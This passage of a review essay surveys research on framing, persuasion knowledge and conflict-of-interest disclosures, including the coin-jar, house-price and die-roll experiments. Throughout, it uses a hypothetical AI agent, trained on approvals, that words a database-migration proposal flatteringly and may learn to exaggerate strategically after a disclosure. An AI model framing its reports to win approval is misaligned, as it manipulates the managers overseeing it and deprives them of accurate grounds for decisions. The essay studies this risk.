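Leong describes a game in which Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2020) found a similar change without any use of words. One player chose a default, the option that takes effect if the second player does nothing. People can read a default as a recommendation, just as they can a flattering frame. The second player accepted the default 90% of the time when the two players' interests were aligned and 58% of the time when they were not.

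In all of these games, the opposing player is more hostile than most proposers who want approval. A messenger in the competitive rounds wants the guesser to be wrong, whereas a proposer wants the approver to say yes, which is often the right answer. The manager and the agent may both want a faster database, so the situation doesn't feel like a contest, and the manager may never become as suspicious as the guessers did.

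### Sources that people don't believe

Framing may also fail when the source lacks credibility, which is a different matter from having an interest in the outcome. The political scientist James Druckman tested this with emphasis framing in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001). In one experiment, people read an article that emphasized either free speech or public safety in covering a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. The emphasis affected their opinions when the article came from the *New York Times*, but not when it came from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid.

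Judged by how much the framing effect shrank, these readers corrected well for the tabloid. But they may not have thought about its motives. A reader can ignore the *National Enquirer* because she thinks it is careless or silly, without thinking it gains anything from her views on the rally. The same reader might be open to a flattering frame from a source that is competent, well respected and paid to win her approval, as experts often are.

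Druckman's other paper from that year, *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects*, used the well-known disease problem, in which 600 people are at risk and participants choose between two programs. One version says 200 people will be saved under the safe program, and the other says 400 will die. The framing effect was much weaker when participants also had advice from a source they found credible, such as their own political party.

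This result is hopeful for approvers, but the advice may work without making anyone more alert to framing. A participant who knows which program her party prefers can choose it without thinking much about how either program is worded. The advice then influences her instead of the wording, and whether she is better off depends on how good the advice is. In the migration example, a second opinion from an engineer with no stake in the project could protect the manager even if she never wonders why the agent wrote "97%".

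More complete information can have a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Anton Kühberger, who told participants the safe program's full result, that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. The framing effect disappeared without participants having to discount anything, as with the outside advice.

Some people also see nothing to correct. In a 1993 study of the disease problem, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown the framing effect whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another only 47% did. Frisch asked about wording in general, not about a speaker with an interest, but people who think it's reasonable to respond to wording have less reason to look for the motive behind it.

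### Trusting one butcher and buying from the other

Keren (2007), in *Framing, intentions, and trust-choice incompatibility*, tested whether people who become suspicious of flattering wording act on that suspicion. In one experiment, people considered two butchers, one who advertised his ground beef as 25% fat and another who advertised his as 75% lean. Most people trusted the first butcher more, but most said they would buy from the second.

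Keren found the same pattern in several experiments and called it trust–choice incompatibility. People give more weight to the negative wording when judging whom to trust and to the positive wording when choosing.

Shoppers know that butchers want to sell meat. When a butcher advertises his beef as 25% fat instead of the more attractive 75% lean, people seem to draw the sensible conclusion that he is more trustworthy. But this doesn't determine where they shop, even though the beef is the same and trust could have broken the tie.

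One possible reason is that people think about the butcher when asked whom they trust, but about dinner when asked where they would buy. Lean beef sounds better than fatty beef, and their distrust of the second butcher may not come to mind when they are picturing the meat.

The choice is also defensible. If both figures are true and the beef is identical, the buyer gets no more fat by going to the less candid butcher. But she takes a risk on everything that neither advertisement mentions, such as how old the meat is. A butcher who volunteers the less attractive figure might also be more likely to tell her about those things.

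The same goes for the manager. Suppose she receives two proposals for the same migration, one saying that 97% of the records will transfer cleanly and the other that 300 will need repair. She may well think the second agent is more honest and still approve the first agent's proposal. She doesn't need to trust the second agent to know the failure rate, since she can calculate it from either sentence, but her trust is relevant to whether an agent would have told her about the oldest customers.

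If candor earns trust but loses the sale, a proposer who cares only about approvals has little reason to be candid.

Leong and McKenzie suggest in their poster that policies based on framing may be ineffective when policymakers and the public have different interests. Their evidence is about guesses, where a player who believed the wording was worthless had every reason to ignore it. Keren's result suggests that purchases and approvals may be harder to change than beliefs. However, both of Keren's butchers wanted the sale, so the experiment can't show how much more the flattering wording would have helped a butcher with nothing to gain.

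### Understanding a hint without accepting it

Some people seem to resist a frame after working out what it implies. The evidence comes from *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math." This sentence presents the two groups as equal but treats boys as the standard. "Boys do just as well as girls" makes the same claim with girls as the standard.

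In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report on equal math scores, written in one of these two ways. They then had to say whether girls or boys are naturally more skilled at math. Afterwards, they saw the report again and copied out the part that had influenced them most. About 71% copied a sentence comparing girls and boys.

Among people who did not copy such a sentence, 77% of those who had read that girls do as well as boys chose boys as more skilled, compared with 35% of those who had read that boys do as well as girls. Among people who did copy one, the figures were 51% and 29%. The framing effect was about half as large among people who named the sentence as an influence.

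These people seem to have understood the sentence's implication and rejected it, rather than missed it and taken the sentence at face value. Holmes and colleagues checked this with a separate test about two invented groups, the Balurians and the Arigans. Participants had to work out which sentence a journalist with a given prejudice would write, and what prejudice lay behind a given sentence. The people who had copied a comparison scored 77% on average and the others scored 75%, so those who had copied one were no worse at reading hints.

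But noticing the sentence was not enough by itself to reduce the framing effect. When Holmes and colleagues replaced girls and boys with children from Montana and Wyoming, people who copied a comparison showed about the same effect as everyone else. Overall, 65% chose Montana when the sentence made Montana the standard, compared with 43% when it made Wyoming the standard. Participants had no stereotype about these states to object to, so they had no particular reason to resist the framing.

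An interested speaker could give people such a reason, but these experiments did not vary who the speaker was or what the speaker wanted. Holmes and colleagues describe their evidence for discounting as indirect because it relies on what people said afterwards about their own judgments. They suggest attributing the sentences to a writer who is badly informed or has opposing political views, to see whether the framing effect shrinks.

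Their results also suggest that being good at picking up on hints can make a person more vulnerable to framing. In the first experiment, people who favored the group that the sentence treated as the standard scored 80% on the test about hints, while those who favored the other group scored 70%. The relationship held when Holmes and colleagues controlled for several other skills, such as reflective thinking. A manager who quickly picks up on what her colleagues imply might likewise be more reassured by "97%" than a more literal-minded manager would be, unless something makes her wary of the source.

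People who resist a framing can also go too far. Holmes and colleagues mention that in earlier experiments, people who named the comparison as an influence sometimes moved in the opposite direction, judging the group treated as the standard to be worse at math. Holmes and colleagues think beliefs opposed to the stereotype may explain this.

### Marking down a proposal because of who made it

In negotiation research, reactive devaluation is the tendency to value an offer less because an opponent made it. In a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues, Israeli Jews read a real peace proposal written by the Israeli side. They rated it less favorably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than to the Israeli government.

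The text was the same, so the participants were not correcting for flattering words. They marked down the substance of the proposal.

Part of any such difference may be justified rather than over-discounting. Suppose that after reading a plan, you think it is equally likely to be good or bad for your side. Your own government would propose 80% of the good plans it considered and 20% of the bad ones, while the other side would propose 40% of the plans that are good for you and 60% of those that are bad for you. The chance that the plan is good for you is then 80% if your government proposed it and 40% if the other side did.

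You would then have rated the same text very differently depending on its author, without making a mistake. The author should matter less when you can judge more from the text itself. If you understood every clause and its consequences, you would learn nothing more from the author's name about whether the plan was good for you, though it might still affect whether you expected the other side to keep its word.

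The participants in the peace study had read the terms, so they had some basis for judging the proposal on its merits. But a peace plan is complicated, and people who aren't negotiators may sensibly wonder what the other side has seen in it that they haven't. The study shows that the source changed the ratings, but not how much of the change was excessive, because there is no known correct rating to compare them with.

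The attribution was also false in the condition where ratings fell. The researchers had removed the usual link between the clue and the facts, as happens in framing experiments that assign the wording at random.

An experiment on reactive devaluation could avoid some of this by using proposals whose results are known. In the migration example, researchers could show managers the plans for past migrations, attribute each plan either to a neutral colleague or to an agent that gains from approval, and ask them to estimate the repair hours. If managers estimated less accurately when they believed the agent had written the plan, they would be over-discounting, whereas if they estimated more accurately, their suspicion would have been useful.

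### Interests that nobody points out

The clearest evidence that people correct for framing comes from experiments that make it obvious that the speaker's interests differ from the participants', for example through the scoring rules of a game. Participants did not have to discover this conflict themselves, so the experiments mostly test whether people discount the framing once they know about the conflict, and provide little evidence about whether they would notice it on their own.

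Keren's butcher experiment is closer to everyday life because shoppers have to work out the seller's motive themselves. Most people in it also chose the flattering wording. That may be a coincidence, since Keren's task differed from the others in many ways, including by asking for a choice rather than an inference.

The distinction greatly changes the framing effect we should expect outside the laboratory. Suppose the two wordings of the migration proposal move managers' estimates 30 hours apart when the managers don't know about the agent's interest, and 10 hours apart when they are told about it. An experiment that announced the interest would show a two-thirds reduction in the framing effect. But if only one manager in four noticed the interest without help, the average effect in ordinary use would be 25 hours, a reduction of one-sixth.

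Leong suggests comparing people's responses to frames chosen by marketers and politicians with their responses to frames chosen by friends. This would be a step toward testing whether people detect a speaker's interest, because participants would have to infer what a marketer wants. The label "marketer" would still be a strong hint that the speaker has something to sell.

A fuller test would need at least three groups: one that hears from a speaker with no stake, one that can work out the speaker's stake from the details, and one that the researchers tell about the stake. The researchers would have to wait until after the decision to ask who stood to gain, because asking earlier would alert participants to the stake. If only the third group corrected for the wording, the problem would be that people don't notice the stake, and telling them about it might be enough to fix that. If the second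 group worked out the stake but still chose as the first group did, noticing it would not have been enough to make them correct for the wording, as with the shoppers who trusted one butcher but bought from the other.

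## Advertising research on knowing that one is being persuaded

Shoppers deal every day with people who stand to gain from what they propose, and usually nobody points this out. Consumer researchers have spent decades studying whether people notice attempts to persuade them and how they respond when they do.

### What people know about persuasion

According to Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, Peter Wright used the term "schemer schema" in 1986 for consumers' skepticism about marketers' attempts to persuade them. He later developed the idea with Marian Friestad. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), they criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics.

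In their model, the recipient of a message draws on knowledge about the persuader, knowledge about the topic, and persuasion knowledge, which is a person's beliefs about how, when and why others try to persuade them. The manager in the migration example might know that the agent's developer trained it partly on approvals, how often old customer records break when a company moves them, and that anyone who wants approval tends to quote the success rate.

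Friestad and Wright also proposed that recognizing a tactic changes what the message means to the recipient. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) applies this "change in meaning" to articles and videos that companies pay for. A reader may find an article genuine and entertaining, then feel deceived when she realizes it is meant to persuade her. Similarly, a manager might at first read "97% of records transfer cleanly" as a test result, and later as something the agent wrote to get her approval. If she feels tricked, she may reject the figure along with the wording.

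People can use persuasion knowledge without resisting the message. Friestad and Wright wrote of "coping", which includes analyzing and interpreting a message as well as rejecting it. Eisend and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson in which people who drew on their persuasion knowledge responded favorably to a persuader who used a credible tactic. A manager who knows how sales pitches usually go might be impressed by an agent that reports the 300 faulty records without being asked.

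### When the motive comes to mind

People don't always use what they know about persuasion. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that shoppers draw on this knowledge when they infer that a salesperson may have a hidden motive. Whether they infer this should depend on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare.

According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, an online summary, the researchers made the motive more or less obvious by having the salesperson flatter the customer before or after the purchase. They varied participants' attention by having them either play the customer or watch.

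When the motive was obvious, both customers and observers used their persuasion knowledge. When it was less obvious, customers were less likely than observers to use it and thought the salesperson was more sincere.

An older theory helps explain why attention matters. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) argued that people first identify what someone is doing, then infer what kind of person would do it, and only then correct for the person's circumstances. The correction is the easiest step to disrupt. In one experiment, participants heard a man read a political speech that he had been made to write. Those who could concentrate took the assignment into account when judging him, but those who were also doing another task did not.

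Part of the gap between customers and observers could be vanity, though, because the customer receives the compliment and may enjoy believing it. Attention clearly matters too, since Gilbert and colleagues' participants had no compliment to enjoy.

The manager may also have little attention to spare. Perhaps she reads the proposal between two meetings and hasn't thought about how the developer trained the agent since she signed the contract a year ago.

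Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, define persuasion knowledge as knowledge of both common marketing tactics and what marketers hope to achieve with them. Only the second kind seems to have mattered much in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments. Chen Xing reports that bringing persuasion motives to mind beforehand, even in an unrelated context, made busy customers more suspicious, while general knowledge about tactics did not. If that holds for approvers, a short reminder of what the agent gains might help more than a training course on framing.

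### Suspicion without a reminder

Sometimes the message itself is odd enough to arouse suspicion. In *Social inferences from choice context*, Bogard, Reiff and colleagues (2024) studied "dominated" options, which are worse than another available option in at least one way and better in none. In their first experiment, 402 Americans imagined shopping for binoculars on Amazon and looked at the selection from a vendor called Silchin. Some saw two pairs, one more powerful and the other cheaper. The rest also saw a third pair, which was slightly weaker than the powerful pair and cost more.

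Adding this pointless third pair raised average distrust of the vendor from 3.41 to 4.57 on a nine-point scale, and the share of people who would keep looking at other vendors from 74.5% to 83%. Nobody had told them anything about Silchin's motives. The question about distrust came before the question about looking elsewhere, so it might have suggested distrust to some people, but Bogard and colleagues report that people in a later experiment drew these negative inferences spontaneously.

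The third pair still made the powerful pair more attractive, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Of the people who had seen the third pair, 84% said they would choose the powerful one if they bought from Silchin, compared with 72% of those who had not. As a group, people became more suspicious of the vendor but were still swayed by the options it offered, much like Keren's shoppers. These are averages, though, so the people who were swayed may not have been the suspicious ones.

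It's also unclear how suspicious they should have been. A vendor might offer a dominated option through carelessness, which would be a reason to doubt its competence but not evidence of a trick. Bogard and colleagues cite a finding that about half of the firms with both high- and low-deductible health insurance plans include a dominated plan.

The manager might become suspicious if the agent offered her three schedules and one was both slower and more expensive than another. But she would see nothing odd in "97% of records transfer cleanly." And if odd proposals did make managers suspicious, training on approvals would probably teach the agent not to make such proposals.

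### What a correction requires

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke's 1994 review, *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, defines mental contamination as unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to unwanted judgments, emotions or behavior. In their account, people can correct for it only if they are aware of it, want to remove it, know the direction and size of its effect on their judgment, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

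Awareness requires recognizing the wording's effect as well as the agent's interest. The manager may know about the interest and still think that the wording had no effect on her, since she can't compare her estimate with the one she would have made after reading "300 records will need repair".

She may also lack the motivation to correct. Perhaps she wants to finish the migration before the end of the quarter, so a low estimate of the repair work suits her. Or, like some participants in McKenzie and colleagues' ground-beef experiment, she may see nothing wrong with responding to the wording.

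The direction and size of the influence are harder to judge. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioned earlier research's assumption that context naturally pulls judgments toward itself and that correcting means pushing them away. In their flexible correction model, which they developed in papers from 1995 and 1997, people adjust their judgments in the direction and by the amount that their own theory of the bias suggests, so they adjust wrongly if that theory is wrong.

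In the earlier example, managers who were given the flattering wording and didn't know about the agent's interest expected 25 hours of repairs, 15 below the best estimate. Suppose the manager starts at 25 and adds back the hours she thinks the wording took off.

| How much she thinks the wording lowered her estimate | Corrected estimate | Distance from the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25 hours | 15 hours |
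| 5 hours | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| 15 hours | 40 hours | 0 hours |
| 30 hours | 55 hours | 15 hours |
| 45 hours | 70 hours | 30 hours |

Her final error is the difference between the effect she assumes and the real effect. If she assumes an effect more than twice the real one, her corrected estimate is worse than her original estimate. In the last row she discounts too much and expects 70 hours of repairs, even though she has noticed the agent's interest and wants to be accurate.

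She can also correct for an influence that had no effect on her. If she had based her 40-hour estimate on records of past migrations, the wording would not have affected it, and adding 15 hours "to be safe" would make it worse.

She might overestimate the effect. She can't tell how much the wording influenced her, so she may judge by how much the agent wanted her approval. But a stronger motive doesn't make a true sentence more misleading. If the agent can only choose between "97%" and "3%", it can't mislead her more by wanting her approval more.

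An experiment at a sunglasses kiosk suggests that people are sometimes too suspicious. Sales clerks flattered some of the 102 participants before they bought, flattered others afterwards, and only chatted with the rest (Florida State University, 2007). Customers reacted negatively to flattery even after the purchase, when the clerk no longer had a sale to win. The researchers called this the "sinister attribution error".

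Calling the customers' suspicion an error assumes that the clerk had nothing to gain after the sale. But shops want customers to come back and to keep what they bought, so some suspicion after the purchase would be reasonable. The experiment is better evidence that suspicion can persist after the obvious reason for it is gone than that these customers were too suspicious.

Even a correction of the right size may not last. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied people who read a store's flattering leaflet. Their university in Hong Kong reports that people corrected their stated opinions for the obvious flattery, but their gut reactions stayed favorable (HKUST, 2010). In one study, 54% of those who chose a coupon immediately after reading picked the flattering store's, compared with 80% of those who chose after a delay.

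A likely explanation is that the liking outlasted the correction. This could easily happen to the manager if she reads the proposal on Monday, reminds herself that the agent wants her approval, and approves it from memory on Thursday. Writing down her corrected estimate on Monday might help.

Chan and Sengupta's work also supports the suspicion that vanity plays a part. According to Scientific American, flattery affected people's gut reactions more if they had just written about something they wanted to change in themselves than if they had written about a trait they valued. The proposal doesn't flatter the manager, so this weakness may not apply to her.

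Warnings have had mixed results. In a passage from their review quoted on the economics website Econlib, Wilson and Brekke report that making people more aware of a bias removed it in some studies and led them to adjust too little in others.

### What a disclosure changes

A disclosure is a statement telling the recipient that the speaker has an interest in the outcome. On sponsored content it might be the word "advertising" or a line such as "Brand X gave me this product". Eisend and colleagues combined 57 data sets from 61 papers that compared people who received such a disclosure with people who did not. (Researchers have since tested "Sponsored" labels in AI chat too.)

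They report each effect as a correlation, r, which is zero if the disclosure makes no difference. The last column of the table converts r into the percentage of people shown a disclosure who would score higher than the average person not shown one. A disclosure with no effect would give 50%. The conversion assumes that the two groups are the same size and that scores in each follow a bell curve.

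| Outcome | r | Share above the average person without a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | .255 | 70% |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | .257 | 70% |
| Resistance, such as skepticism | .110 | 59% |
| Attitude toward the brand | −.108 | 41% |
| Credibility of the source or message | −.132 | 40% |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −.023 | 48% |

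All of these effects are statistically significant except the one on intention. Disclosures helped people understand what the content was for, made them think slightly worse of the brand and the source, and had little if any effect on what they planned to do. Each outcome was measured in a different but overlapping set of studies, so some of the drop from one row to the next may reflect differences between the studies.

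Eisend and colleagues then fitted a path model, which estimates how much of a disclosure's effect runs through each intermediate step. Recognizing content as advertising had almost no total effect on people's attitude toward the brand (−.023, not significant), while understanding its persuasive intent clearly lowered it (−.326). In the model, recognition had two effects that nearly canceled out. It helped people understand the persuasive intent, which lowered their attitude toward the brand, but it also helped them remember the brand, and people had a slightly better attitude toward brands they remembered.

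A label saying "written by an AI agent" might therefore help the manager little, and less than a sentence saying that the agent's developer rewarded it for approvals. Similarly, disclosures in the meta-analysis that mentioned persuasive intent raised understanding of it by .449, compared with .203 for the others, although the first figure is based on only six effect sizes.

The path model is weaker evidence than the simple comparisons. Researchers controlled who received a disclosure, but not who understood the persuasive intent. People who already dislike a brand may be quicker to see its content as manipulation, so brand attitude may partly affect understanding. The correlation between the two also comes from only about 1,000 people.

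Disclosures that came after the content lowered brand attitude by .348, compared with .048 for other disclosures, and credibility by .423, compared with .014. Perhaps people who learn about the sponsor late feel deceived, or perhaps they overcorrect when revising an opinion they have already formed.

If the manager marked down a proposal heavily when the agent's interest appeared at the bottom, but barely when the same sentence appeared at the top, at least one of these reactions would be wrong, because the proposal and the interest would be the same in both cases. The meta-analysis doesn't quite show that people behave like this, because studies with late disclosures may also have used different products and kinds of content.

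Disclosures helped adults recognize advertising (.300) but hardly helped children and adolescents (.019). The harm to brand attitude shrank over the years the studies cover, while the effect on persuasion knowledge held steady. People may have become used to disclosures, so that they still understand them but mind them less.

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, covers persuasion knowledge in general, not just disclosures. It describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which persuasion knowledge mostly led to more coping and less favorable views of what marketers do, though results varied considerably between studies.

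None of these averages measures a change in the framing effect, because comparing people with and without a disclosure doesn't vary the frame. A disclosure could make people more negative about everything without changing the effect of the wording. Suppose telling managers about the agent's interest raised their estimates from 25 to 32 hours after "97% transfer cleanly" and from 55 to 62 hours after "300 will need repair". They would all be more skeptical, but the wording would still change their estimates by 30 hours.

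The averages also can't show whether people discounted enough, since these studies mostly measure attitudes, which have no correct answer. Suppose a blogger accurately discloses that "Brand X paid for this post." If she accepts payment only for products she already likes, readers have little reason to think worse of the product, so even the small average drop in brand attitude would be over-discounting. If she praises whatever she is paid to praise, readers should ignore the praise completely, and the same drop is probably too small.

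## Experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test whether people discount advice enough when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest, meaning that the adviser's personal gain is at odds with the duty to give good advice. Unlike an attitude toward a brand, a judgment about a jar of coins can be checked against a correct answer by counting the coins.

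### Guessing the value of a jar

The 147 participants, all undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, worked as advisers or estimators. Each adviser examined a jar up close, knowing it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator then read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. They repeated this for six jars, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions each time.

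Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were off by more than $5. In the no-conflict condition, advisers earned money on the same scale, and estimators knew this. In the other two conditions, advisers earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. Half of these advisers' estimators didn't know this, and the other half saw it disclosed in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Advisers in every condition could also earn a bonus for an accurate private estimate, which shows what they believed.

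Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the average results. The two rows on discounts follow from the others by subtraction.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Discount taken (suggestion minus guess) | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |
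| Discount needed to match the no-conflict guess | $2.27 | $5.95 | $9.95 |
| Estimator's average error, too high or too low | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. On average, advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested values $7.10 above theirs. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the suggestions by $2.67 more than those who didn't, but the suggestions had risen by $4, so their guesses ended up higher. The increase in the guesses' error was statistically significant, though the increases in discounting and in the guesses themselves could both be due to chance.

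Advisers' suggestions were $7.68 higher with a disclosed conflict than with no conflict, and estimators took off an extra $3.75, about half of the increase. With an undisclosed conflict, suggestions were $3.68 higher and estimators took off an extra $1.08, less than a third of the increase. Disclosure helped estimators remove a larger share of the exaggeration, but the exaggeration was about twice as large.

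This calculation treats the no-conflict guess as the right answer, which is debatable because people tended to guess too low even when nobody was misleading them. The jars held $18.16 on average. Measured against that value, estimators who saw the disclosure needed to take off $6.00 and took off an average of $6.02. They still had the largest errors of the three groups, so some of their guesses must have been much too high and others much too low. An undisclosed conflict did no measurable harm by this standard, because the inflated suggestions offset the estimators' own low guesses.

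Cain and his colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using houses, whose value people could judge better. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four homes near the campus, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers also saw the tax assessment and recent prices of similar homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers copied out the disclosure by hand so nobody would overlook it.

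Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those with a disclosed one about $255,000. Estimators subtracted about $11,200 without disclosure and $25,600 with it. This time the difference was statistically significant. But the disclosed conflict had added about $51,000, so estimators again removed only roughly half. Estimators earned $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

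The house experiment became the main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated it and again found that disclosure led advisers to give more inflated advice. She found little or no effect on recipients' estimates, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice. When she combined her results with those of Cain and colleagues, however, recipients earned less with disclosure than without it. The evidence that disclosure changes what advisers say is therefore stronger than the evidence on how recipients respond to it.

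### Why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect recipients to discount the advice and inflate it further to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Suppose, in the migration example, that repairs will take 40 hours and the agent wants the manager to expect 30. If it thinks she'll believe whatever it writes, it writes 30. If it thinks a disclosure will lead her to add 10 hours, it writes 20. If she then adds only 5, she expects 25 hours, which is further from the truth than the 30 she would have expected without the disclosure.

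Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that this explanation is odd, because a purely selfish adviser who profits from inflating the advice should already be inflating it as much as possible. Disclosure can make things worse only if advisers were holding back before, perhaps out of conscience or fear of seeming ridiculous.

Two of the 2011 studies tested the explanations separately. In the study of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected recipients to dismiss advice that was too obviously inflated. In the study of moral licensing, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if the adviser disclosed the conflict first. This is strong evidence about what people think is acceptable, but it doesn't show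 how much of the extra $4 in the coin experiment came from moral licensing.

The distinction matters for an AI agent because moral licensing depends on something like guilt, which the agent may not have. Strategic exaggeration could develop without guilt or even planning, if training rewards whichever proposals managers approve after reading the disclosure.

### Why recipients take off too little

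To discount advice by the right amount, recipients need some idea of how much a conflict of interest changes it. Cain argues that most people have the wrong idea, because they picture a corrupt expert who lies on purpose, when bias is more often unintentional. A patient who is sure that her doctor would never lie may therefore see no reason to discount the advice. Cain cites research in which many people accepted that gifts from drug companies might influence doctors in general, but few thought this applied to their own doctor.

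Another reason may be anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered, even if they know it is irrelevant. Cain and Moore tested whether a warning about the motives of the person suggesting the number would prevent this. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that the numbers were random, or saw a vague warning like those that financial firms print.

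Students who saw the high numbers gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who saw the low numbers. The warnings made no significant difference. With about 14 students for each combination of number and warning, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the warnings, but they clearly didn't come close to eliminating the numbers' influence.

A 1999 mock-jury study by Reid Hastie and colleagues, which Cain also describes, shows how people can discount a request and still be anchored by it. The median award was $15 million when the plaintiff asked for $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the plaintiff asked for $50 million to $150 million. Both medians were the lowest amount in the requested range, which looks like skepticism. But roughly tripling the request more than tripled the median award, even though the judge had told jurors that the lawyers'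 recommendations were not evidence.

People can also lose trust in advice and follow it anyway. In the first experiment in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled. Advisees saw only nine dots and had to guess how many of the 900 were filled. Advisees earned $5 if their guess was within 10 of the correct number, while advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

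| | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average advice, above the true number | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Average guess, above the true number | 14 dots | 100 dots |
| Trust in the advice (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.98 |
| Advisee's average earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 |

Advisees who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but on average they did not discount it. Their average guess was slightly above the average suggestion, although a few extreme guesses may explain this. They had very little information of their own, since nine dots are almost no evidence about 900. The manager is in a similar position if she has never migrated a database.

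A second opinion can give recipients something to compare the advice with. In the last of the 2011 studies, people who had only one piece of conflicted advice took it roughly at face value, whether or not the adviser disclosed the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, the second opinion helped only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each came with an accurate description of the adviser's interest, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

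### Trusting less and complying more

A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. To study this, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two die rolls, each with its own list of prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked the worse roll.

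When the adviser recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers followed the advice if they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. Those who knew trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and thought it would be more uncomfortable to say no.

Loewenstein and colleagues call one source of this pressure "insinuation anxiety". Before the disclosure, rejecting the advice could just mean that the chooser preferred the other prizes, but afterwards it might suggest that she thinks the adviser is corrupt. The other is the "panhandler effect", in which refusing to help feels mean once both people know what the adviser wants.

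If these explanations are right, the pressure should weaken when the adviser can't tell why, or whether, the chooser refused. It did weaken: choosers were less likely to follow bad advice when they learned of the conflict privately from an outside source, when they chose in private, or when they had time to think. The manager might therefore do better to learn about the agent's training from her own technical staff than face to face from a friendly salesperson. She may not feel awkward about offending the software itself, but these experiments don't show whether that is so.

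Choosers were more likely to follow advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, which is the opposite of over-discounting. This happened even when they knew all the prizes and could see that the advice was bad.

### When a conflict looks like a qualification

In other settings, disclosure increases trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) studied blogs in one field study and five experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*. The disclosures were short, clear and conspicuous, but they appeared among other information that readers wanted. Readers could take a disclosure as a sign of the blogger's expertise, which made the post more persuasive.

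Disclosing a conflict of interest can increase trust because it can also suggest expertise. Companies are more likely to pay people whose opinions are respected, and a doctor who discloses that a drug manufacturer funds her research is also telling patients that she does research on the drug. Patients make a mistake if they consider her expertise but overlook her conflict of interest. Whether people make this mistake seems to depend on how carefully they think about the disclosure. Readers who had the time and attention to consider what it meant reported less trust, as in the die-roll experiments.

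A line such as "our agent learned from thousands of managers' approvals" might also have this double meaning. A busy manager could take it to mean that the agent is experienced, while one who stopped to think might realize that the agent had learned to get approvals.

### Rejecting good advice

The advice in most of these experiments was bad, so participants benefited from discounting it. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, tested what happens when a conflicted adviser gives good advice. In their first experiment, 374 people chose between two lotteries, Portfolio A, worth $17 on average, and Portfolio B, worth $13. The adviser recommended A, and half of the participants also read that the adviser would get a $10 bonus if they chose A.

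The disclosure lowered the share who chose A from 93% to 85% and raised the share who wanted a different adviser next time from 14% to 33%. Both changes also occurred among participants who could see every prize and didn't need the adviser to tell them which portfolio was better.

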